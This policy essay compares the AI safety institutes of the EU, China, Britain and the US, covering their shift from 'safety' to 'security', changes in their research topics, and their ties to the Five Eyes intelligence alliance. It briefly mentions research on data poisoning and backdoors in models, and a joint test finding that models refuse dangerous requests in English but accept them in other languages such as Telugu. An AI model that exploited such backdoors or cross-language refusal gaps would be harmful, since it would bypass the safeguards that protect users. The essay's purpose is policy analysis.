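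The EU also funds this research through a different part of the Commission. CORDIS's *Security of robust AI systems* describes a call, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, for work on data poisoning and inputs that fool models. Unlike CSE's and DARPA's programmes, the call includes certification. If a method reliably detects tampering, companies could be required to use it before selling a product, so European researchers have a route from a paper to a legal requirement that Canadian researchers lack.

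### China: a voice abroad, powers elsewhere

China has no single institute like Britain's. In February 2025, Chinese universities, state-linked research bodies and laboratories presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to institutes elsewhere. It gives foreign researchers a point of contact and brings together Chinese scientists' views on frontier risks.

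Other bodies hold the legal powers, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules cover political content as well as harm in the usual sense, so a Chinese "safety" test may measure whether a chatbot repeats banned opinions. No formal link between CnAISDA and a signals intelligence organisation could be found. Because the ruling party can direct all of these bodies, the lack of a published link is weaker evidence that they are separate than it would be in France or Canada.

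### The turn from safety to security

The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" on 14 February 2025 (UK government, *AI Safety Institute*). The American institute dropped "Safety" that June, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Critics feared that research on threats to the state would replace research on harms to the public.

Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* interprets the British change as a move from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting AI-based crime and security threats. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* adds that a government plan published the month before, which relied heavily on AI, never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". The plan's wording is some evidence of the government's mood but little evidence of what the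 institute researches. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, by contrast describes the new mandate as broader.

The published lists of topics are a better test than the name:

| | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or weapons; effects on society, including bias; the safety and security of systems; loss of control | Hacking; weapons-related science; crime; loss of control; effects on society; manipulation of people |
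| United States | Standards for safety, security and testing; ways to authenticate AI-made content; known harms | Voluntary standards; hacking, biological and chemical risks; foreign models, including possible backdoors and foreign influence |

Bias is the topic that Britain's institute has most clearly dropped. In 2023 the institute set out to examine bias among other effects on society, but its 2025 agenda doesn't name it as a research area. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected at the time that ministers had explicitly removed it.

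The institute kept most of its other research and expanded some of it, so its agenda does not appear to have narrowed to cyber defence. In 2025, after the change of name, it began research on society's resilience, which covers people who rely too much on AI, disruption to jobs and the spread of AI-made content. It also kept its work on persuasion, including a study in which people and chatbots try to work out whether the other player is lying.

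In response to criticism, the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are mostly fair, but neither addresses bias. They are also somewhat inconsistent with the government's announcement on the same day of a new team on criminal misuse, which is a change even if it is a good idea.

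The charge is stronger against the United States. According to press reports from March 2025, NIST had already removed references to responsible AI and fairness from the agreement that outside research partners sign, and added a reference to "ideological bias". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the new name by arguing that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He was announcing a different policy, which he considered an improvement, so he largely conceded the critics' point about topics.

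An institute can narrow its list of topics without publishing less research. The American centre kept publishing evaluations after it dropped "safety" from its name, and its output fell sharply only in August 2026. UK AISI kept part of its agenda secret but still published trend reports, released open software and gave large grants for university work. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its openness. Staffing and funding figures for each topic would better show whether security work is crowding out everything else, but neither body publishes them in enough detail.

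Public research on a topic does not end when one institute drops it. CIFAR and ordinary science councils both fund work on bias, for example. But the researchers they fund have less access to models than UK AISI does. A Canadian professor with C$100,000 can test a released chatbot for discrimination, while UK AISI can examine models before release, when developers can still correct them at little expense.

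### The network and the Five Eyes

Civilian institutes and signals agencies cooperate internationally through separate channels. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare ways of testing models and have run some tests together, including one led by Singapore that covered ten languages.

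That exercise dealt with a problem that matters to signals agencies, which is that a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but accept it in Telugu. The members used models with published weights, which any of them could run without a company's permission. Joint tests of unreleased commercial models would be harder to arrange, because each developer decides which governments may test its models, and the American government may also have a say.

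The Five Eyes agencies have cooperated on intelligence for decades and share secret material. Their public cooperation on AI is mostly joint guidance on securing systems and data. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States take part in both the Five Eyes and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through different bodies in each. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but was not a founder of the network. The other founders, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, are outside the Five Eyes.

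No published agreement appears to connect the international network of AI safety institutes with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a foreign group had poisoned a popular open model, it could tell CSE and GCHQ the same day. Warning the institutes in Tokyo or Singapore would require declassifying the finding or having a separate intelligence arrangement with those countries. The institutes could share their results with the agencies more easily, because much of what the institutes learn about open models is not secret.

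Agreements between pairs of countries fill some of the gaps. Besides its partnership with Australia, Britain signed a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany in June 2026. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and said he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. UK AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These standards could reach China, which is in the G20 but belongs to neither the network nor the Five Eyes.
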